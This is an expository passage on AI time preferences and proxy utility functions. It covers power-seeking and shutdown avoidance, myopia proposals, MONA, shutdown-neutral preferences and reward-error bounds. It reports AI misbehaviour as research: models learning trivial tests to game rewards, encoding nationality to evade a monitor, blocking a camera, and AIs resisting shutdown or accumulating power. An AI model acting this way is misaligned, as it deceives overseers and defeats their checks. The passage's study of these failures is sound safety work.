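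The mathematician David Blackwell introduced a finer criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one for every discount factor close enough to 1. Since sooner is better at any discount factor below 1, a Blackwell-optimal agent doesn't delay a payoff when waiting gains it nothing. But it would wait a thousand years for a single payoff of 100.01 rather than take 100 now, because the wait is worthwhile at every discount factor close enough to 1. If the payoff is a steady flow of benefits, the agent counts a ten-year delay as the loss of ten years' benefits, but it accepts any finite delay that permanently increases the flow.

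A deadline also makes the totals finite. An agent that must press the button by year 100 can't rely on it being pressed later, so it can't put the job off forever. But if it doesn't discount, it has no reason to press the button before the last moment. The go player does better under a deadline and stops taking lessons once too little time remains for them to be worthwhile.

A constant hazard rate has the same effect as exponential discounting, so every year of delay costs something. The table compares the four repairs.

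| Repair | Ten-year delay of a single payoff | Ten-year delay of an endless flow |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward | No cost | No cost |
| Blackwell optimality | Matters only as a tie-breaker | Ten years of flow, which any permanent increase outweighs |
| Deadline in year 100 | No cost | 10 of the 100 years |
| Hazard rate of 1% a year | 9.5% of the expected value | 9.5% of the expected value |

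The hazard rate is a less reliable fix than the table suggests, because an agent may be able to change it. An agent with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year can expect 100 years of flow. If it could reduce the rate to 0.1 percent, it could expect 1,000 years. An agent that cares only about the flow would spend up to 230 years protecting itself and delivering nothing, rather than start at once and accept the higher risk.

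### How long to wait

Tannira and Bettencourt apply one rule to these cases. An agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect when the two rates become equal. With the doubling reservoir, the rates never become equal, so a patient agent waits forever.

If growth slows down, the rule gives a date. Suppose a button pays one unit for every year the agent has waited before pressing it. After τ years, pressing it is worth

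V(τ) = τ·e^(−ρτ)

The payoff grows by one unit a year, so after τ years its growth rate is 1/τ. That rate is 100 percent after one year, 10 percent after ten and 5 percent after twenty. The agent presses the button when the growth rate falls to its discount rate ρ, at τ = 1/ρ. An agent with a 5 percent discount rate therefore waits 20 years, and one with a 0.1 percent rate waits 1,000. At a discount rate of zero, waiting another year is always better, so the agent never presses the button. The agent with the 0.1 percent rate would give up most of the value by pressing in year 20, since the present value of doing so is only 19.6, compared with 368 for waiting 1,000 years.

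An agent that doesn't discount can wait forever even if the payoff has a ceiling. Suppose a reward grows at 20 percent a year at first, and the growth rate then shrinks by a factor of e every ten years. The reward never exceeds 7.4 times its starting value. An agent that discounts at 5 percent a year collects it after about 14 years, and one that discounts at 0.1 percent collects it after about 53. The agent that doesn't discount keeps waiting for smaller and smaller gains and never collects the reward.

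Risk can end the wait in such a case. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when growth is uncertain, a risk-averse agent subtracts ησ²/2 from the growth rate, where σ is the size of the random swings and η is how strongly the agent dislikes risk. If σ is 20 percent and η is 1, the subtraction is 2 percent a year. In the last example, the agent that discounts at 0.1 percent then waits about 23 years instead of 53, and the agent that doesn't discount at all also waits about 23 years. A patient AI may therefore act fairly soon, but only because its utility function also includes risk aversion.

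### Investing before delivering anything

Patience also changes what an agent does while it waits. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an organism that can use its energy to grow or to reproduce. If the number of offspring is proportional to the energy used to produce them, the organism should put all its energy into growth until an extra unit of size adds energy at a rate no higher than the discount rate, then switch entirely to reproduction. In biology, this discount rate is the death rate plus the population's growth rate, so animals in dangerous environments should mature earlier and smaller.

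An AI that can build more computers before it starts looking for a cure has to choose when to stop building. If it discounts at 5 percent a year, it stops when another computer would add less than 5 percent of its cost each year. At 0.1 percent, it keeps building even when a computer would take up to a thousand years to earn back its cost. If its utility function counts every unit of output equally, it delivers nothing until it stops building. If the first units are worth more than later ones, the best plan is to deliver some output while still building.

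Patient agents also invest in information. Suppose an agent has a safe option that pays 0.9 at every step and an untested one with a 1 percent chance of paying 1 at every step and a 99 percent chance of paying nothing. Trying the untested option once reveals which. By Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, an agent with γ = 0.999 should try it, even though it will almost certainly lose 0.9 by doing so and can gain only 0.1 per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 should try it only if the safe option pays less than about 0.09. For any safe payoff below 1, an agent with γ close enough to 1 should try the untested option.

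### Accepting delay for safety

Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian who counts future lives equally should care far more about safety than about how fast technology advances. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay loses only a tiny share of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

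If the benefits last a billion years, an agent that doesn't discount breaks even when it delays them by 10 million years, or one percent of that time, to gain one percentage point of safety. This result depends heavily on the agent not discounting at all. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the same gain in safety justifies a delay of only about ten years, even if the benefits never end. A rate that seems negligible when planning for a decade therefore shortens the acceptable delay by a factor of a million.

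Bostrom's argument also depends on whose benefits count. As he acknowledged, someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. An AI that weighed all possible future people equally could accept a delay that every living person would reject, and the AI and those people could all be reasoning correctly from their own utility functions.

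### Power and the discount factor

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved versions of this for Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between a fixed set of states and collecting a reward in each. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

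How strongly an agent tends to seek power can depend on its discount factor, γ. For example, an agent with randomly drawn rewards might have one action that shuts it down for good and another that leads to a hallway with three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the shutdown state and the hallway, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for half of reward functions. With γ close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. The best of the four final states is one of the rooms three times out of four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

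Turner and colleagues study agents that maximise average reward. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They prove that for most of the resulting functions, the best policy avoids any given final state if others are available. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make staying alive the better choice, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

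The result does not always require patience. If one action gives the agent a copy of every option that another action gives, plus some more, the first tends to be optimal at every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. But few environments have such exact symmetry. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that an action can increase power at one discount factor and not at another. Short-sighted policies might tend to gather power that is useful immediately, while Blackwell-optimal ones might gather power that is useful in the long run.

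Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs cover only perfectly optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Their results also give equal weight to all reassignments of the rewards, although designers try to choose good reward functions.

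Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A discount factor near 1 can make power more valuable to an agent, but it doesn't remove the agent's other values.

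Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. This is weaker evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it can act. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis and argues that the thesis predicts behaviour better if future agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

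### Making AI impatient on purpose

If patience makes gathering power worthwhile, designers might try to prevent this by making an AI very impatient. In an online forum, one participant proposed giving experimental AIs a "half-life" of utility much shorter than a human's, and lengthening it as people came to trust them. The participant's example was an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter, so the participant estimated the gain from taking over the world at roughly 10³⁰, which is close to 2¹⁰⁰. If the fastest takeover needed more than 100 half-lives, discounting would cancel the gain. With a half-life of one second, any plan that took longer than 100 seconds would not be worth starting.

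*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a cut-off instead, for an AI that only answers questions. The AI's utility is zero after a certain date, so it gains nothing from a deception that would benefit it only after that date. It might even describe the deceptive plan to its overseers if doing so gave it utility before the cut-off. For this to work, the AI needs a clock it can't alter, perhaps one based on radioactive decay.

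Both proposals require designers to know how quickly a harmful plan could succeed, and a more capable AI might need less time. They also leave the AI unconcerned about later harm. One critic of the half-life proposal imagined an AI that enjoys throwing bricks and doesn't care that a brick will hit someone two seconds later. An AI this impatient would also be useless for finding cures.

Another participant objected that an impatient AI could accumulate power without planning to. If making paperclips also brings in money, machines or influence, each short plan leaves the AI better equipped for the next one, and both paperclips and power can grow exponentially. Impatience limits this more if the AI has to choose between making paperclips and gaining power. By the waiting rule, it should then invest in power only if power grows faster than the discount rate, which is about 69 percent per second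 for a half-life of one second. The participant also pointed out that the AI would still start a takeover that required no sacrifice, and might chase a tiny chance of an enormous immediate gain.

People also disagree about whether an intelligent AI would stay short-sighted. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that an AI must model lasting objects, such as rocks, even to pursue short-term goals, and that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it. This participant considered a myopic AI possible but very unnatural, and expected most programs that can plan long-term to have long-term goals too. Others replied that plenty of clever people are short-sighted, and that an AI could know a rock will last for centuries without caring. Neither side had an experiment to settle the question. The answer partly depends on how the AI acquires its goals,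 since a designer who writes a utility function can choose its discount rate, but a developer who trains a model can choose only the training procedure.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build short-sightedness into training. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an AI with γ = 0, so that only the reward for the current step shapes each action. An overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer's judgement about the future in effect replaces the AI's own discount factor, so the AI can learn to take steps that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer expects them to.

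MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI uses early steps to set up an undeserved reward later. In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were much better. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

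In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision. In the third, a simulated agent earned a reward for moving a block to a target, and learned under ordinary training to obstruct the camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both hacks. It worked even when the overseer's estimates of future usefulness were noisy. But when the overseer's approval depended on how the actions had turned out, multi-step hacking could return even with γ = 0.

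These were two-step tasks and a toy grid world, designed to make the hacks easy to see. An AI trained with MONA can still earn a reward through a single bad step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained one step at a time can behave coherently over many steps, as language models do when they write whole paragraphs by predicting one word at a time. If the developers have given the model a stable character, it might carry out a long plan that the training never rewarded. MONA therefore removes one source of long-term scheming but can't guarantee that the model will be short-sighted.

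The method also rules out brilliant plans that look like mistakes, because an overseer won't approve them. An example is the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues consider this drawback too great for today's systems, and recommend studying the method for future AI whose plans people can't evaluate.

### No preference about how long the agent runs

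The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to keep an AI from resisting shutdown without making it impatient. He uses the word "trajectory" for each possible life of an agent up to the moment of shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as preferring a ten-year trajectory in which it makes more money for its user to one in which it makes less. But it should have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

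Suppose an AI earns 10 units of utility a year and doesn't discount future utility. A one-year life is worth 10 units to it and a ten-year life is worth 100, so it strongly prefers the longer one. If each length has a 50 percent chance, its expected utility is 55. Giving up one unit to raise the chance of the longer life to 90 percent would increase its expected utility to 90, so it makes the trade. Thornley's agent ignores the change in probabilities and compares the options separately for each length. The trade would leave it with 9 units instead of 10 in a short life and 99 instead of 100 in a long one. It would be worse off either way, so it refuses.

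The lack of preference also differs from indifference to completion time, which the slightest advantage on either side can break. No improvement, however large, gives Thornley's agent a preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley compares this to a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The person prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still has no preference between it and pistachio. Such preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no single utility function can represent them.

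Critics of incomplete preferences worry that an agent with such preferences could make a series of trades that each seem acceptable and end up paying for something it could have had for free. To protect itself, it might then complete its preferences and start to care how long it runs. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. He and his co-authors have also tested a training method on simple reinforcement learning agents. They gave an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and hid its earlier choices from it, so it learned to choose between lengths at random. The method worked well in that setting.

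The proposal concerns when the agent stops running, not when it finishes its task. An agent that runs for ten years could deliver a cure in year one or in year nine. Both trajectories have the same length, and the agent's preference between them depends on its utility function. If that function contains a single payoff and no discounting, an agent that never resists shutdown may still make patients wait eight years longer than necessary for the cure.

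## How errors in a utility function become bad choices

An AI that accepts shutdown but delivers its cure eight years late may have a proxy utility function that matches people's preferences in most other respects. How much people lose from the mismatch depends on how the proxy approximates their preferences. It might give every possible outcome nearly the right value, be nearly right on average, rank most pairs of outcomes correctly, or include most of the things people care about. Without further assumptions, only the first kind of approximation puts a firm limit on how badly the AI can choose.

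### Small errors on every outcome

Let U(x) be the value of outcome x by the target preferences and V(x) its value in the proxy utility function, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let x* be the best available outcome by the target preferences, and y the outcome the AI chooses because it has the highest V. Then

U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI preferred y to x*. The regret, U(x*) − U(y), is therefore at most 2ε. The proof also covers gambles, because if the error is at most ε on every prize, it is also at most ε on any average of prizes.

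The AI's regret can reach this bound. Suppose two cures are worth 0.80 and 0.78, and the proxy value is 0.01 too low for the better cure and 0.01 too high for the other. Both then have a proxy value of 0.79, so the AI may choose the worse one, with a regret of 0.02. The bound also requires U and V to be on the same scale, and designers can use whichever scale brings the two functions closest together.

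The proof depends only on the errors for two outcomes, the best one and the chosen one. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when an AI should trust its learned model of the world. The AI replaces an established policy with a new one only if the predicted advantage is larger than the combined maximum errors for the two policies. If the predicted advantage is 5 and each error is at most 2, the new policy is better by at least 1. If the predicted advantage is 3, the new policy may still be better, but the AI should first gather more evidence. Choosing an outcome whose predicted value is within δ of the highest adds at most δ to the AI's regret.

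Designers don't know in advance which outcome the AI will choose, so checking just two isn't enough. They need the utility function's error to be small for every outcome the AI could bring about, and a more capable AI can bring about more of them.

Suppose people discount the value of a cure at 5 percent a year, the AI discounts it at 0.1 percent, and both give a cure today a value of 1. If every available plan delivers the cure within a month, the two values differ by at most about 0.004 (ε), so the AI's choice is worse for people than their best option by at most 2ε, or about 0.008. But people value a cure in ten years at 0.61 and the AI values it at 0.99. For a cure in eighty years, the values are 0.02 and 0.92. If the options include such late dates, 2ε is larger than the whole value of the cure, so the bound no longer limits how much people can lose. Given a choice between a 60 percent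 chance of a cure today and a 61 percent chance of one in ten years, the AI waits, and people get an option worth 0.37 to them instead of 0.60. How well the AI's utility function approximates people's preferences therefore depends on how long its options allow it to wait.

### Small errors on average

Suppose an AI can choose among 10,000 plans for finding a cure, the best of which is worth 0.9. The proxy is exactly right about 9,999 of them. It assigns a value of 1 to the last plan, which is worthless, perhaps because it only fakes the trial results. The average error is 0.0001, but the AI chooses the worthless plan and its regret is 0.9. With a million plans and one such mistake, the average error is a hundred times smaller, but the regret is the same.

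Testing would probably miss the mistake. If the designers check 100 plans at random, they have a 1 percent chance of including the worthless one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for reward functions that an AI learns from data. Good results on a test set show only that the function is accurate on that kind of data. But an AI that optimises the function will behave in new ways, and the function may be wrong about those.

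Overrating a plan is also more dangerous than underrating one. If the proxy had given the best plan a value of 0, the AI would have chosen the second-best plan, which is probably almost as good in a list of 10,000.

An AI that maximises less strictly would be safer here. If it picked at random among the 100 plans with the highest proxy values, it would get the worthless one only 1 percent of the time. If the AI is at most C times as likely to pick any given plan as the designers are to test it, its expected error is at most C times the average error in the test. When the AI picks from the top 100 plans, C is 100 and the expected error is at most 0.01. When it always picks the top plan, C is 10,000 and the limit rises to 1, which gives no protection.

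Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under a mild condition, there are proxies with arbitrarily little information about the designers' preferences that still lead to better results than acting in complete ignorance, provided the AI stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for the information a proxy must contain to keep the expected result above a safety threshold when an AI optimises perfectly. This minimum is the product of two numbers. The first grows as an AI with an arbitrary goal becomes less likely to produce something acceptable. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome. If that chance is at most one in a million, naming one safe outcome is of little use, and the proxy needs information about roughly a million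 alternatives.

The amount of information required depends on the inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an AI with an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and the chance of attaining any given outcome is one in a million. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues describe a case that involves far larger amounts, an AI that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension assumes only that it reveals nothing about outcomes outside the same cluster. A proxy that generalises better than this might need less information.

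### Errors during training

The 2ε bound describes an AI that finds the maximum of its proxy. Training a language model is more gradual, and the effect of an error depends on where the model starts. Developers often judge a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, by the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this measure counts all errors equally, even though their effects can be harmful, negligible or helpful.

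In the simplest case Shang and colleagues study, training changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 1 percent of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.5) 30 percent of the time and bad answers (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.16, so the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, while the push towards the best is only 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. It would help if the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, because the push towards that answer would then be slightly negative and the push towards the best answer would rise to 0.0099.

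Errors about answers that the model almost never gives before training have little effect, at least if training is limited. The one worthless plan among 10,000 might therefore do no harm to a lightly trained model, although a more thorough search would find it. These proofs cover simplified models that answer a single question. In experiments with real language models, measures that weighted errors by their likely harm usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. Researchers disagree about how much proxy errors matter in practice.

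### The distance between two reward functions

Suppose one reward function gives 0.001 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and another gives −0.001 for a cure and 0 otherwise. They never differ by more than 0.002, yet an AI with the second function will avoid curing anyone. By the first function, the AI forgoes a reward of only 0.001, so the 2ε bound still holds, but 0.001 is all it could have gained. Multiplying the first function by a million moves it far from the original but changes none of the AI's choices. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the plain distance between two reward functions can be tiny when they rank all policies in opposite orders and huge when they rank them identically.

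STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, removes the differences that don't matter before it measures the distance. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. **Remove what can't affect the ranking of policies.** Designers can choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole history, these additions cancel out except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every policy. This is called potential shaping. It also makes no difference whether a coin flip earns 10 for heads and 0 for tails, or 5 either way. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only in these ways, STARC takes the one with the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
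2. **Remove the scale.** Divide all the rewards by that length.
3. **Measure.** Take half the plain distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

In a single choice between a cure now, a cure in ten years and no cure, people who discount at 5 percent a year assign the options values of 1, 0.61 and 0, while the AI assigns 1, 0.99 and 0. For a single choice, the first step amounts to subtracting each set's average, which leaves 0.46, 0.07 and −0.54 for people and 0.34, 0.33 and −0.66 for the AI. Dividing each set by its length gives 0.65, 0.10 and −0.75 for people and 0.41, 0.40 and −0.82 for the AI. The STARC distance between them is 0.19. The distance between the reward of 0.001 and its negative is 1, the largest possible.

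The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random. People and the AI rank the three options in the same order, but they rank some random policies differently, so their distance isn't zero. For example, the AI is indifferent between a certain cure in ten years and a 99 percent chance of one now, while people would lose 0.38 by accepting the delay.

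Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. They prove that whenever an AI switches to a policy that scores at least as high on its proxy, the regret is at most a constant times the STARC distance. They also prove that for some such switch, the regret is at least another constant times the distance. In a given environment, the worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

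In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. In a simulation of a robot arm, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The final halving was left out, so the largest possible distance was 2. Two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, and a function and its negative had 1.71. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but they were too inflated to show whether a proxy was close enough to trust. Computing the distance also requires the target reward function, which designers usually lack, so the measure is most useful in theory and in experiments where the researchers chose the target themselves.

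### Small errors that add up over time

STARC compares reward functions under one shared discount factor, so it can't detect that an AI has people's reward function but a different γ. The discount factor also determines how much damage a small error in the rewards can do. If the reward at each step is wrong by at most ε, the error in the total is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the total can be wrong by 10ε, and at γ = 0.999 by 1,000ε. The regret is at most twice this error, by the argument above.

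Suppose an agent can finish its task now for a single payoff of 1, or linger. Lingering is worth nothing to people, but the proxy mistakenly assigns it 0.01 per step, perhaps because the designers wanted to encourage progress reports. With discount factor γ, lingering forever has a proxy value of 0.01/(1 − γ). This is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, so the agent finishes, but 10 at γ = 0.999, so the agent never finishes.

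The agent can delay forever even if it only ever plans to wait one more step. If it lingers for one step and then finishes, it gets 0.01 + γ instead of 1. At γ = 0.999 that is 1.009, and the comparison is the same at every later step. The agent lingers whenever the mistaken reward is larger than 1 − γ, the share of the reward for finishing that it loses by waiting one step. If an AI discounts at 0.1 percent a year, a mistaken yearly reward of slightly more than 0.1 percent of a cure's value is enough to make it postpone the cure indefinitely.

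A high discount factor also increases the total that the agent could earn, though. If the largest reward is 1 per step, the largest total is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1 percent of it. Suppose finishing the task started a payoff of 1 per step. At γ = 0.999 this payoff would be worth 1,000, and lingering would still be worth 10. The agent would finish immediately, since each step of lingering would gain it 0.01 and lose it 1. The error is dangerous when it recurs at every step but the true payoff comes only once, because a higher discount factor then increases the total error without increasing the payoff.

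Designers can reward progress without this problem by using potential shaping. They give each stage of the work a positive number Φ, higher for later stages, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from stage s to stage s′. An agent that moves forward far enough gets a bonus, but one that stays where it is gets (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is negative. These additions don't change the ranking of policies.

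Errors in an AI's model of the world can add up faster than errors in its rewards. For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and R, Zhu and colleagues limit the error in an action's predicted value to

H·ε_r + ½·H(H − 1)·R·ε_p

Here ε_r is the largest error in a reward, and ε_p is the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next situations. With 100 steps and rewards of up to 1, the total can't exceed 100. An error of 0.01 in the rewards adds at most 1 to the error in the total, while an error of 0.01 in the probabilities can add 49.5, because a wrong prediction early on can put the agent in the wrong place for all the remaining steps.

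### Planning with the wrong discount factor

An AI can also have the right rewards and discount them wrongly, for instance because its designers misread how people discount. Suppose the right discount factor is γ, the AI plans with a lower factor β, and rewards lie between 0 and r. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, show that the AI loses at most

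r·(γ − β)/((1 − β)(1 − γ))

An AI that plans with discount factor β when the right one is γ can lose at most r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − β), where r is the largest reward available at each step. Each term is the total from earning r at every step under that factor. If the right factor is 0.99 and r is 1, the largest possible total is 100. An AI that plans with 0.98 could lose up to 50 of it, and one that plans with 0.9 could lose up to 90.

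The same limit applies to an AI that is too patient, but it is too high to be much use. If people's factor is 0.9 a year and the AI's is 0.999, the formula gives a limit of 990, while people can't lose more than 10, their largest possible total. They can still lose a good part of that. Suppose one project yields 1 a year for ten years, starting now, and another yields 1 a year forever, starting in twenty years. To people, the first is worth 6.5 and the second 1.2. To the AI, they are worth 10 and 980, so it chooses the second.

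A wrong discount factor is harmless in many situations. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, note that in any finite environment the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is high enough. If 0.995 and 0.999 are both above that threshold, confusing them does no harm. The discount factor also makes no difference if the AI's actions don't affect what situations come next, because the AI should then take the highest immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand's bound is therefore smaller when actions have less influence on the future.

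A discount factor that is too low can even improve the result. Petrik and Scherrer trained a program to play Tetris by estimating the value of each position. A line removed late in the game counts as much as one removed early, so the right discount factor is 1. With that factor, the program removed about 4,000 lines per game, counted without discounting. With a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed slightly more than 20,000. Their explanation is that real rewards arrive only when a line disappears, on average every 2.5 moves, while errors in the estimates enter at every step, so lowering the factor reduces the accumulated errors more than it distorts the real rewards. The lingering agent has the same problem in a more extreme form.

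A shorter horizon also helps when the AI has a poor model of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an AI that estimates what its actions do from n samples of each action in each situation, then plans with a discount factor β no higher than the right one. With probability 1 − δ, it loses at most

r·(γ − β)/((1 − β)(1 − γ)) + (2r/(1 − β)²)·√(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

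S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. Π is the number of policies that would be best at discount factor β in at least one world with the same rewards. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than people would want, and it shrinks as β rises towards γ. The second is the loss from relying on a faulty model. It shrinks as the AI collects more data, but grows with β.

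At β = 0, the AI takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be best (if there are no ties) and a faulty model of the future can't mislead it. As β approaches 1, almost any policy could be best in some world. With ten situations and two actions, the number of policies that could be best rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. With so many candidates and little data, the AI is likely to pick one that looks good only because of a mistake in its model. This resembles the choice among 10,000 plans, except that the errors are in the AI's beliefs about the world rather than its utility function.

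*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates the bound for random worlds of this size where the right factor is 0.99. The bound is lowest at β = 0 if the AI has fewer than 50,000 samples, and at β = 0.99 if it has more than 900,000. Jiang and colleagues found less extreme results in experiments on 1,000 such worlds. The AI saw only 5 to 50 trials of ten steps each, but some intermediate factor usually worked best. The best factor rose with more data but on average stayed well below 0.99. They saw the same pattern with a search program that had an accurate model but too little time to explore it. Looking a moderate number of steps ahead worked best, and the best number grew with more time. Lefebvre and Durand add that a short horizon may be especially helpful when the AI sees only part of its situation.

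Designers may therefore want to set an AI's planning discount factor lower than people would choose, and raise it as the AI's model improves. If the AI starts out more patient than people, lowering its discount factor brings it closer to their preferences and gives its errors less time to add up.

### When the proxy leaves out the finishing date

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose proxy utility function is right about the attributes of the world it includes but omits others that people care about. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point getting more of one requires giving up some of another. The AI keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy any further.

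If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the AI can raise the proxy by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, so the process has not yet settled down.

This may be harmless if the omitted attribute can't fall very far. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designers included. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. This holds, for example, if each further unit of an attribute gives people less and less value relative to the resources it takes. The second is that the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

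Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, the system eventually leaves people worse off than they were when it started.

A proxy utility function can also omit the date a task is finished. Suppose an AI can deliver a cure now with a 60 percent chance of success, or improve it first, which divides the chance of failure by e every ten years. People value a sure success at 1 and lose 0.02 for each year of delay because of the illness in the meantime. The proxy includes only the chance of success.

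| Year of delivery | Chance of success | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 80.1% | 0.66 |
| 14 | 90.1% | 0.62 |
| 37 | 99.0% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 99.998% | −1.00 |

People would want the AI to deliver the cure after about seven years, but the proxy keeps rising after that, so the AI never delivers it. For the first seven years, the AI's work is exactly what people want, so nobody watching it would see that the proxy leaves anything out.

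Giving delay too little weight is much less harmful than leaving it out. If the proxy subtracted 0.01 per year of delay, half of what people lose, the AI would deliver after about 14 years, with a regret of 0.04. If it subtracted only 0.001, the AI would deliver after about 37 years, with a regret of 0.41. As the weight goes to zero, the delay and the regret grow without limit.

A deadline also limits the damage because it stops the omitted attribute from falling far. If the AI has to deliver by year ten, it does so with an 85 percent chance of success. People value that plan at 0.65, almost as much as the best plan. Designers can set a deadline without knowing exactly how much people mind each year of delay.

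The theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy while the AI is working. As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. It would improve the cure only in ways that keep the original delivery date. But it is generally hard to build an AI that leaves alone many things nobody has told it about.

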